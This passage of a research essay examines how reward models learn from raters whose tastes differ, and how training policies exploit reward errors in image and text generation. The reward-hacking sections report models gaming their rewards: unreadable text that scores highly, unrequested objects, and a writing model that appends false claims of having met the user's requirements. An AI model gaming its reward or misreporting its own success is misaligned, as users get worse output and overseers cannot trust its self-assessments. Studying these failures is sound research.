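The same gap between averages and individuals appears for ordinary photographs. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) collected online beauty ratings of 900 images from 757 people, each of whom rated 225. The average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976, but individuals' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.40. In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 images twice. Brielmann and Pelli conclude that shared taste accounts for 19 percent of the variance, stable personal taste for 58 percent, and unrepeatable variation for 23 percent.

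Those percentages probably understate shared taste, because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations. If a rating is a sum of parts as described above, the correlation between two raters already equals the shared proportion of the variance, so shared taste accounts for about 40 percent and private taste for a little under 50. The follow-up also collected both ratings in one sitting, so people may have remembered some of their answers, which would make private taste look more stable than it is. Taste in photographs still seems to be about half private, so a reward model could learn the average rating almost perfectly and predict many individuals' ratings badly.

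A model may predict a person's ratings poorly because their taste is private or because their ratings are noisy, and the poor prediction alone doesn't show which. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) trained models on five people's ratings of 477 paintings. The models predicted the five-person average better than they predicted any individual's ratings. The paper suggests noisy ratings and too little data per person as the likely causes. But averaging reduces the effects of both noise and private taste, so either could explain the result.

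Successful prediction is more informative, because nobody can predict pure noise. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model that uses 15 of a new person's image ratings to predict their others. It did better than several reward models that give an image the same score for everyone, including HPSv3, so something in those 15 ratings must carry over to other images.

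### Different weights and opposite values

The beholder index measures how much private taste there is but does not describe what it consists of. Suppose Ana and Cleo both like rich colour and realism, but Ana cares twice as much about colour and Cleo twice as much about realism. They will disagree about a picture that gains colour and loses the same amount of realism, but both will welcome one that gains both. Ben dislikes rich colour, so any gain in colour that pleases Ana and Cleo makes the picture worse for him. A model can improve for everyone if people differ only in how much they value the same qualities, but this is much harder if some people dislike a quality that others like.

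Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, examined which of these situations holds in ten public data sets, with about 20,000 people. The data covered faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells. Higashi described each item by its position on a few dimensions common to all raters and compared four models of how people respond to them:

- A population model makes the same prediction for everyone.
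- A reweighting model lets people care more or less about each dimension, but everyone values the same end.
- A reversal model also lets a person value the opposite end.
- An item-specific model adds personal responses to particular items that their positions do not explain.

Each model used a few judgements from a person outside its training data to predict that person's other judgements. If the reversal model predicts better than the reweighting model, some people's tastes differ in more than emphasis.

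For faces, the reversal model was generally no better than the reweighting model. Higashi could not interpret its small advantage in two data sets. Because a reweighting model can partly imitate reversals, Higashi also estimated each person's weights directly from their ratings. Among 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces, none had weights that pointed against the population's overall. In a larger data set of 2,501 people, 1.6 percent did, but requiring everyone to value the same ends did not make the predictions worse. Higashi concludes that reversals for faces were not statistically detected, which is weaker than saying that nobody has them.

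The artwork data came from 553 people, who typically rated 479 works each. With 100 ratings from a new person, the population model's predictions correlated with that person's other ratings at 0.432. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.554, and reversal raised it to 0.575. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for differences in emphasis, with reversal adding 0.021.

Raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. On average they leaned toward figurative works, but 28 percent leaned toward abstract ones. The distribution of preferences had a single peak, so this minority was not a separate group. The average lean was only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral, and a bell curve centred there would put about 27 percent of people on the abstract side. The minority is therefore roughly as large as one would expect from an ordinary spread of tastes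 around a weak consensus.

The 28 percent refers only to this one direction. When Higashi considered all dimensions together, 9.6 percent of raters had weights that pointed against the population's. The comparable figure was 3.1 percent in a second sample of 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, who rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Higashi reduced the first sample to the size of the second and still found much larger individual differences in it, so the number of raters does not explain the gap. Culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale might explain it, but two samples are too few to tell.

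These figures give a rough idea of how many people are in Ben's position. If a reward model's score followed the population's average taste in artworks, about one in ten people in one sample and one in thirty in the other would have weights that opposed it. A developer who recruited raters only from the second sample might conclude that such people are very rare.

They would also be hard to identify from personal details. The model's estimates of individual taste predicted how much someone preferred abstract art, but did not predict the person's age, sex or declared interest in art. The 129 students also rated fashion and landscapes, and those who departed from the majority in this way for one kind of image were no more likely than other students to do so for another. Balancing a group of raters by age and sex may therefore do little to balance it by taste.

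People can disagree a lot without valuing opposite things. Jokes had the weakest shared taste of all the data sets, with each joke's average rating accounting for only 8 percent of the variance among 11,067 raters. Yet allowing for raters with reversed preferences barely improved the predictions. In one set of photographs, 29 percent of 175 raters fell on the opposite side of the main direction from most people, preferring still lifes and close-ups to landscapes and architecture, but nobody's taste was opposed to the population's overall. In another set of photographs, allowing for reversals made no clear difference.

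Higashi reanalysed existing data without registering the hypotheses in advance, and interpreted the pattern for artworks only after seeing it. A simulation of raters whose tastes varied continuously reproduced that pattern, which supports the interpretation. The exact percentages apply only to these samples.

### Unstable answers and stable biases

Raters of AI output sometimes have to judge things they have no opinion about, whereas people in the studies of art could at least like or dislike the pictures. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 the content gave no basis for a stable preference. They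 selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the count does not show how common the problem is.

In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. One person gave the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Someone could also find a picture of a turquoise harbour cheerful on Monday and garish on Thursday. The variance model would treat the difference as error, although both reactions are responses to the picture.

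Slight preferences are especially unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, but in only 59 percent (17 of 29) of those where they had first called one response slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on strong preferences, which makes the test cleaner, but a gradual drift in style may consist largely of differences that raters would call slight.

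Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the result. In a set of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. If consistency is related to taste in a similar way, a developer who keeps only consistent raters will shift the average taste as well as reduce the noise.

Changes between sessions can make taste look less stable than it is. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports that people's own ratings fluctuate over time by more than an AI system's error in predicting them. This could happen even if their taste never changed. A perfect prediction of someone's steady taste would differ from a new rating only because of noise in that rating, while an old rating would differ from the new one because of noise in both. With Leder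 and colleagues' variances for paintings, the typical difference from a new rating would be about 0.8 points for the prediction and 1.1 points for the old rating on the seven-point scale.

Some of the change may be real, however. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked people of different ages to rank paintings and photographs. They found that the rankings were generally rather unstable, and most stable in early to middle adulthood. Someone who tires of a style between two sessions will look inconsistent even if they answered carefully both times.

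A stable answer doesn't have to express taste, either. A rater who always clicks the left-hand picture will seem perfectly consistent if the pairs are shown again in the same order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a check that would catch this, in which people rated pairs of AI responses again with the order reversed. On a five-point scale, their ratings moved by an average of at most a third of a point.

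Reversing the order would not catch a rater who marks down every turquoise sea because their screen has a blue cast. They would appear to have a strong personal taste. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with instructions, where a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be entirely consistent while judging something other than what the developer intended. A rater who takes "aesthetic quality" to mean sharpness would be just as consistent.

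If raters share a bias, it increases the variance between works and so counts as shared taste. The preference for images with attractive faces may be an example. Raters who favoured a picture of a harbour because a good-looking person stood on the quay would probably favour it again a week later, and they would agree with each other.

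## Exploits of the reward model that raters reject

In the clearest cases of reward hacking, the score rises but the raters whose choices the reward model is supposed to predict would reject the result. We can call this a hack without deciding whose taste is correct, because the reward model is wrong about its own raters. When a reward model instead copies a bias that its raters share, they at least get what they chose. The published examples of hacking include broken pictures and unreadable text, but also styles that many people might like.

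### How training finds a reward model's errors

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that reward models such as ImageReward and HPSv3 learn from a finite set of comparisons and are accurate only for images like those in the set. Training can quickly push a policy toward images unlike these. The reward model still scores such images, but no rater's choices support the scores.

Some of these unsupported scores will be too low, which does little damage because the policy just makes those images less often. Others will be too high, and the policy will make more of those images. Suppose an image model draws a harbour with two suns once in 10,000 pictures, and the reward model scores this mistake one point above every other picture. If τ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 0.1, the best policy under the training objective multiplies the odds of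 a second sun by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and draws two suns in 69 percent of its pictures. An error too rare to show up in any test of the reward model's accuracy can therefore dominate the trained model's output.

He and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea. They compared each image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models, and penalised only the images that the training reward ranked unusually high. Penalising about 10 percent of each batch was enough to prevent hacking in their experiments, which suggests that a small share of the images caused most of it. But the remedy relies on the other two models being right when they disagree with the first, and where taste is concerned, an unusually high score might reflect a merit that the other two don't measure.

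A reward can also mislead by leaving things out. Some developers reward image models according to how well a text-recognition program can read the lettering in their pictures. *GDRO* (2026) describes models that enlarge the lettering until it dominates the image. The image loses detail and no longer fits the prompt, but it still gets the maximum score. The program correctly scores the lettering as legible but measures nothing else about the image.

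Preference scores also have gaps, although they are meant to cover everything raters care about. Shen, Li and colleagues report that several methods of training FLUX.1-dev directly on preference rewards, including one of their own, produced images that human evaluators rated as less realistic than the original model's.

### Extra limbs and deep colours in Janus-Pro

The over-saturated Janus-Pro pictures came from a larger experiment in which Hong and colleagues compared four training rewards. The first was HPS, the score learned from human preferences. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt. The third was an alignment scorer, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. They tracked eight measures of quality over about 3,000 training steps.

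Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training with HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but made the pictures match their prompts less well, and the measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or the alignment scorer made the pictures match their prompts better, but they became simpler and scored lower on aesthetic measures. Adding the detector to HPS made the gains steadier, but the pictures were still over-saturated. PickScore, which was also trained on human choices, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. It tends to give lower scores to the vivid colours that HPSv2 rewards, so the difference between the two scores may reflect different tastes rather than spurious gains in HPS.

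Hong and colleagues also found malformed objects and bodies under all four rewards, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalize such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as containing artifacts and the other as free of them. HPS scored the artifact-free image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is no better than chance (101 correct, give or take 7). For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, it scored the clean image at 0.3293 and the flawed one at 0.3362. ImageReward did better, with 133 pairs right and 7 tied. Aesthetic Score, a widely used predictor of how attractive an image is, got 84 right, which is worse than chance, so training on it might encourage artifacts.

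The remedy, called ArtifactReward, is an additional reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains artifacts. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question, keeping the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The final version got 161 of the 202 pairs right. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each training reward for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

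| Training reward | Realism (1B) | Aesthetic (1B) | Realism (7B) | Aesthetic (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + artifact penalty | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + artifact penalty | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Alignment scorer | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
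| Alignment scorer + artifact penalty | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + artifact penalty | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The penalty raised realism in every case, by 0.06 to 0.19. It also lowered the aesthetic grade by 0.06 to 0.09 whenever the reward included HPS. Hong and colleagues expected this trade-off because the penalty makes colours less exaggerated.

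Hong and colleagues describe the artifacts as a loophole that the policy exploits, but the table only partly supports this. The smaller model's realism rose under all four rewards even without the penalty, so none of those runs would count as hacking with respect to realism under a definition that requires the trained model to do worse than the original. The larger model does fit their description when trained on HPS, since its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and to a lesser extent when trained on the detector. Elsewhere, the rewards seem to have left an existing fault in place, since a reward that is unaffected by extra limbs gives a model no reason to draw fewer or more of them.

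Whether HPS training harmed the larger model also depends on the weight given to realism. The benchmark's combined grade weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetic quality at 0.1. Training on HPS lowered this grade from 0.469 to 0.451. If the weights for realism and aesthetic quality were swapped, the model would score 0.469 both before and after HPS training. Adding the artifact penalty improves on HPS alone under either set of weights, so the case for using the penalty is stronger than the case for calling the HPS run a hack.

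### When an artifact is a fault

The first version of the question in ArtifactReward was whether the image contained artifacts "that look not realistic". A picture of a man with a bear's head would fail this test even if the user had asked for one. Automatic rewriting partly fixed this problem, and the final version covers only unintentional artifacts, with an instruction to disregard "intentional surreal elements". But it does not include the user's prompt, so the judge has only the picture as evidence of whether the bear's head was intended. The question also lists irregular lighting as a possible artifact, which could count against many expressionist paintings.

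Other reward models do badly when a user asks for something odd. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request lighting, colour, detail and other qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad. They then showed reward models two pictures, one made from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and tested whether the models could tell which better fitted the new request. A large language model supplied the correct answers, and human ratings agreed closely with it. HPSv3 chose correctly only 38 percent of the time, and PickScore 85 percent. BLIP, which matches images to text and has no training on preferences, was right 97 percent of the time, so the requests were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 scores conventionally attractive pictures so highly that their appeal can outweigh what the user asked for. It gives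 Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while attractive AI-generated images can reach 10 to 15.

HPS and its successor, HPSv3, thus have opposite faults. HPS doesn't penalize unwanted errors like an extra arm, while HPSv3 gives lower scores to images that are strange by design. Guo and colleagues don't regard the second fault as a technical failure, because the developers of such models set out to find generally pleasing images, but they object to that aim.

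Many of Hong and colleagues' examples can be judged against the user's request instead of against realism, which is the wrong standard for pictures in general. Their prompts include "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a bird above a scissors". A surrealist may love five-legged cows and still agree that one is a poor answer to the first prompt. This objection is weaker when a prompt leaves the style open. Most users probably still don't want a fifth leg, but that is a guess about what they like, and checking it would mean asking them.

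Saturation is harder to judge against the request, since "a harbour at dusk" does not rule out an orange sky. Hong and colleagues nevertheless say their penalty suppresses both distorted objects and over-saturated colours. A developer who adds it to remove extra limbs will also get less saturated colours, whether or not raters wanted them.

### Unrequested people, ornaments and anime

Some changes leave anatomy intact and don't contradict the prompt. The supplement to *HPSv3* describes training Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with each of four reward models. With HPSv2, the model added meaningless accessories, objects that the prompt had not mentioned, and decorative spots and light effects. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking and report much less of it with their own HPSv3, but they base the comparison on example pictures and had an interest in the outcome. They also report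 that all four reward models improved the pictures' aesthetic appeal. Raters' choices are supposed to answer questions such as whether a glowing spot is a meaningless decoration or a pleasant one.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two further drifts in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. They built a reward model that works on an image generator's compressed internal representation instead of the finished picture, and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from the data set behind HPSv3. They then trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against it and used PickScore, which played no part in the training, as a check. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, the image model sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts had not asked for any, and it drifted toward anime or illustration whenever the prompt did not specify a realistic style.

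The human figures may result from the raters' preferences. The data set's instructions to raters included "do not only consider the text and image correlation", so a rater could properly choose an appealing picture with an extra person over a plainer one that followed the prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues notice the same tendency in their reward model, which favours attractive images with small mismatches over less attractive ones that follow the prompt strictly. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that raters lean toward attractive faces, which could add to the effect. A figure on the quay is an error if the user asked for an empty harbour, however appealing it is, but if the user asked only for a harbour, it may be an improvement, and we would need to know which version that user prefers.

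The drift toward anime is even harder to call a hack. Anime is popular, and the prompts in question left the style open. Users who want a photograph can apparently still get one; they only have to ask for it. The HPSv3 raters were mostly young, and it wouldn't be surprising if they liked illustration.

The main evidence on the other side is the decline in PickScore. But PickScore is also a reward model, trained on different people's choices, and its score could fall because those people like anime less. The drift also appeared in the same training run as the unrequested figures, so the decline could be due to either. A more direct test would show raters the same scene as a photograph and as an illustration, both generated late in training. If they chose the illustration, that would show the reward model had learned their taste, whereas choosing the photograph would show it had not.

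Even in that case, the model could have learned it too well, since with a low τ nearly all of the output can follow the taste of a modest majority of raters. The result would look like a collapse even though the reward model had made no error about its raters. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes hacking of human-preference rewards as a collapse to recurring styles, colours or visual templates that the reward model favours. That description fits both a policy that has exploited an error and one that has taken a modest majority taste to an extreme.

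*DeRaDiff* (2026) builds a judgement of taste into its measure of reward hacking. It states that hacking shows up as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour, and measures it by a statistical distance between sets of images. By this standard, a model with bolder colours has hacked its reward even if everyone prefers them. The paper labels three models as mildly, moderately or severely hacked according to how loosely training held them to the original model. All three fall within the range of settings where the paper says human appeal rises fastest. Because it measures appeal by PickScore, this doesn't show whether people liked or disliked the "severely" hacked pictures.

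### Self-praise and gibberish in writing

Examples from language models are easier to judge. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-32B-Base on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. One version, trained with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score, began to follow its texts with explanations of how well they met the user's requirements. These explanations had an average length of 417, out of 1,872 for the whole response, or 22 percent.

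A second version, Writing-Zero, learned from a reward model that compares two texts, writes a critique and then scores both. Writing-Zero's self-explanations averaged 58 out of 1,292, or about 4 percent. A model that had only imitated examples of good writing averaged 125 out of 1,251, so some self-explanation occurs without a reward to exploit. Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so the difference between the first two versions could come from either change or both.

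Jia and colleagues observe that models trained on human feedback often claim to have met the user's requirements perfectly when the text has not. Some readers might welcome a note on why a poem has the form it does, but a false claim of success seems unlikely to satisfy anyone's taste. It adds nothing to the text, misinforms the reader about it, and mainly serves to raise the score.

The first version's responses also became largely unreadable early in training, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, ahead of Writing-Zero at 8.29 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. On a separate reward model, which Jia and colleagues had trained on their own test questions, it scored 2.83, below Writing-Zero's 3.84 but still above the original model's 1.23.

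The reward model that led to gibberish was more accurate than Writing-Zero's on ordinary pairs of texts. It matched human preferences on 64.7 percent of pairs in one set of creative writing and 62.8 percent in another, while Writing-Zero's matched 57.5 and 54.8 percent. This fits He and colleagues' account for images. A reward model's accuracy on texts that people have already compared is weak evidence of what will happen once training leads the policy to write texts unlike them.

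Human evaluators were less decisive when Jia and colleagues used each method to train a model that had first learned from examples. Across 166 requests, they preferred the version trained on pairwise critiques 28 times and the conventional one 18 times, and called 120 a tie. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance. A vulnerable reward model may do much less harm when training starts from a model that already writes competently.

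### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 percent more frequent. The words appeared in metaphors and became more common over later models. Much of the increase came from responses to users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

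OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets examined. The developers had intended to reward playfulness, but the reward in effect counted mentions of these creatures as playful.

The habit then spread to responses where this reward did not apply. As mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop contributed. Developers used some of the model's own outputs, which already contained goblins, as examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many more goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March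 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy instructions.

Whether this was reward hacking depends partly on where the goblins appeared. In Nerdy mode, the model raised its score by mentioning them because they were an easy way to seem playful. This was a mild exploit if users wanted wit, but correct learning if they enjoyed the goblins. Elsewhere, the model earned no Nerdy reward for mentioning them. The habit had carried over from Nerdy mode, so users who had never chosen that personality got part of it anyway.

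The goblins also show a limit of judging outputs one at a time. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. A rater who saw one might reasonably prefer that response, and a reward model that predicted this choice would be right. The annoyance comes from repetition across responses, which a rater can't see in a single comparison. The same may be true of turquoise seas and anime, since someone who likes each picture can still object to getting nothing else.

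### Which verdicts depend on taste

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether anyone who saw the output and knew what the user had asked for could defend it.

| Outcome | Best available defence | What the charge of hacking depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text with a high score | None | An error in the score |
| False claims that a text meets the request | None | An error in the score |
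| Lettering that crowds out the picture | The lettering is legible | A quality that the reward leaves out |
| Extra limbs in a requested photograph | None, though training may not have caused them | A quality that the reward leaves out |
| Unrequested people and objects | The prompt left room for them | What the user meant |
| Goblins outside Nerdy mode | Some readers find them charming | Whether users wanted that personality |
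| Goblins in Nerdy mode | The user asked for playfulness | Taste, and tolerance for repetition |
| Saturated colours, light effects and anime | Many people may like them | Taste |

Every party would reject the first four outcomes, even those who otherwise disagree about art. Some are weaker examples of hacking than others, because a fault that was present before training, as the limb faults may have been, isn't evidence that training exploited the reward model. Asking the user can usually settle the next two, though the answer may not hold for anyone else.

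In the last two rows, the word "hack" already implies a judgement of taste. A researcher who applies it to saturated colours assumes either that raters would not want them or that the raters' preference should not count. The first assumption is empirical, and raters can refute it, but the second requires a reason to overrule them.

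## Average taste and the people it does not fit

Suppose most raters like pictures of harbours in saturated colours, a reward model predicts this correctly, and an image model learns to make them. Ben, a user who can't stand these pictures, gets them anyway. They have none of the faults that any rater would reject, such as extra limbs or unreadable text. If the average taste is the true reward, the image model has learned it without reward hacking, and Ben can only object that the developer chose the wrong target.

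This defence works only if training follows the average taste. There is more than one way to average the tastes of people who disagree, and developers rarely choose one on purpose.

### What one score hides

A reward model turns a 70-30 split between two pictures into a reward gap of 0.85, whether every rater is unsure or two groups firmly disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected. They add a third case, in which some raters have no preference but still have to pick. If 40 percent of raters always prefer picture A and the other 60 percent don't care and pick at random, A gets 70 percent of the votes even though nobody prefers B.

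If two groups are certain of their preferences, the developer might offer two styles, but if 60 percent don't care, the developer can make A for everyone and no one will mind. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test based only on anonymous choices must be wrong at least half the time in one of two such cases.

Showing raters the same pair twice separates unsure raters from certain ones, but it helps less when some raters pick at random and the rest have firm preferences. If 60 percent pick at random, 30 percent of all raters will contradict their first answer. The same rate could also come from raters who all have a weak preference, so the developer also needs to offer a "no preference" button. Saravanan and colleagues tested this method only on simulated raters whose second answer did not depend on remembering the first.

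### How preference learning counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how standard training combines the preferences of raters who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an output to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any output.

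In elections, the Borda count gives each candidate points based on its rank on each ballot. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank rich harbours (A) first, natural ones (B) second and grey ones (C) last, while the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Picture | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (A) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Natural (B) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Grey (C) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

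B wins with a score of 1.4 to A's 1.2, even though 60 percent of raters prefer A to both B and C. B scores higher because every rater prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters will choose B over A, when only 40 percent do. Suppose a policy starts by producing A, B and C equally often, and τ, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 0.1. The best policy under the training objective then produces B about 95 percent of the time.

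This looks like the exploits that raters reject, because the score misrepresents the raters' preferences and the policy gains reward from the error. More data would not correct the error, which comes from fitting a single score to two groups. Yet B is a sensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of raters put A last. Someone who thinks a compromise should beat a majority favourite would say that training found the right picture. It therefore seems better to call the outcome the product of a voting rule that nobody chose than to call it a hack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every training objective of this kind is implicitly a rule for collective decisions. It also cites an objection to the analogy, which is that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model's possible outputs vary continuously.

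The winner can depend on pictures that nobody ranks first. Suppose A and B appear equally often in the comparisons, a share c of the pictures are grey harbours, and two pictures of the same kind are evenly matched. A's average chance of winning is then 0.55 + 0.05c and B's is 0.45 + 0.55c, so A scores higher if grey harbours make up less than a fifth of the pictures, and B if they make up more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that this sensitivity persists with unlimited data. In one of its examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two wins. HPSv3's data include pictures from old models such as Glide and Stable Diffusion 1.1, and adding or removing such pictures could change the winning style even if people's taste stayed the same.

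Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters may have a reason to lie. In the example, if slightly more than a third of the majority falsely claimed to prefer grey harbours to natural ones, B would lose enough points for A to win.

The Borda result does not cover every way of collecting choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, training follows majority preferences and favours any option that beats all others head to head. Recording only the winner of each vote can have a similar effect. If many raters judged each pair of harbours and the developer kept only the majority's choice, A would beat both B and C in the data and get the highest score. So whether a model makes natural or rich harbours can depend on how the developer records the same raters' votes.

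### Strength of preference

A single choice shows which picture someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal, so the average benefit falls. Similarly, 60 percent of people might find an orange dusk a little nicer while the rest find it unbearable.

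Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average of people's rewards. Adding ten points to all of Ana's rewards changes neither her choices nor the ranking of policies by average reward. But it could change the ranking under a rule that maximises the reward of whoever is worst off, since Ana might no longer be that person. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only rules that add up people's rewards with fixed weights avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

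Average reward and a Borda count can favour different outputs. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but direct preference optimisation ranks the medium ones first. Guo and colleagues report a similar complaint from the team behind the image model Flux Krea, who say that averaging people's preferences about pictures produces compromises that satisfy nobody.

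Both Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal the average reward. The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every output. This seems unlikely for pictures of harbours, because rich colours probably divide people more than natural ones do. It is also unclear whether strong feelings about a picture should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The risk is smaller with pictures, but a few people who hate orange could still decide what everyone else sees.

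### Who loses as the average rises

Even if training raised the average rating perfectly, many people could lose. Suppose each step of extra saturation changes a person's rating by an amount w, which is positive for those who like saturated colours and negative for those who don't. Let w follow a normal distribution across people, with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ. After t steps, a person's rating has changed by wt and the average rating has risen by μt. The people who lose are those with negative w, and their share is

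P(w < 0) = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the mean is a quarter of the standard deviation, 40 percent of people lose. If the two are equal, 16 percent do. A losing share of 28 percent, the proportion of Higashi's art raters who leaned toward abstract works against the average preference, corresponds to μ/σ of about 0.58.

The formula does not include the number of steps, so further training makes every existing loss larger without creating new losers. When 28 percent lose, each step lowers their ratings by 0.62σ on average and raises everyone else's by 1.05σ, so the average rating rises by 0.58σ per step for as long as training continues. If the average rating is the true reward, no amount of saturation counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

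A reward model trained on people's choices would still misjudge the minority, because its scores add up from step to step. If the same 72 percent of people choose the more saturated picture at each step, a model trained only on pairs one step apart would predict that after five steps 99 percent prefer the new picture to the original. The true figure would still be 72 percent, because the minority's preference is settled, but the formula treats them as hesitant people whom a bit more colour would win over.

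The assumption that people's ratings change by the same amount at every step favors the model, since hardly anyone wants ever more saturation. Suppose instead that each person has an ideal level, that ratings fall with the square of the distance from it, and that the ideals follow a normal distribution with 28 percent of them below the starting level. The average rating then rises until saturation reaches the average ideal, where 39 percent of people like the picture less than the original. If saturation increases by twice that amount, half of people prefer the original, and the average rating is back where it began. The result would count as a hack under the definition only if saturation went beyond that point.

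### Training data without the contested pairs

Newly annotated pairs entered the HPSv3 training set only if confidence in the verdict was 0.95 or higher. In a sample record in the supplement to *HPSv3*, eight matching votes out of nine gave a confidence of 0.98, so confidence is not simply the share of votes. A simpler rule illustrates the effect on contested pictures. Suppose nine raters judge each pair and the developer keeps it if at least eight agree. A pair that splits the public 90-10 would then be kept 77 percent of the time, a 70-30 pair 20 percent, and a 60-40 pair 7 percent.

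The contested pairs that survive the filter also look settled, because the majority's choice wins in 99.8 percent of the 70-30 pairs among them. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn a reward gap of about 6 instead of 0.85. In the example of the three kinds of harbour picture, the filter would keep the pairs that compare a natural picture with a grey one, on which everyone agrees, and drop most pairs that include a rich picture. The reward model would then have little evidence about the style that most people like best.

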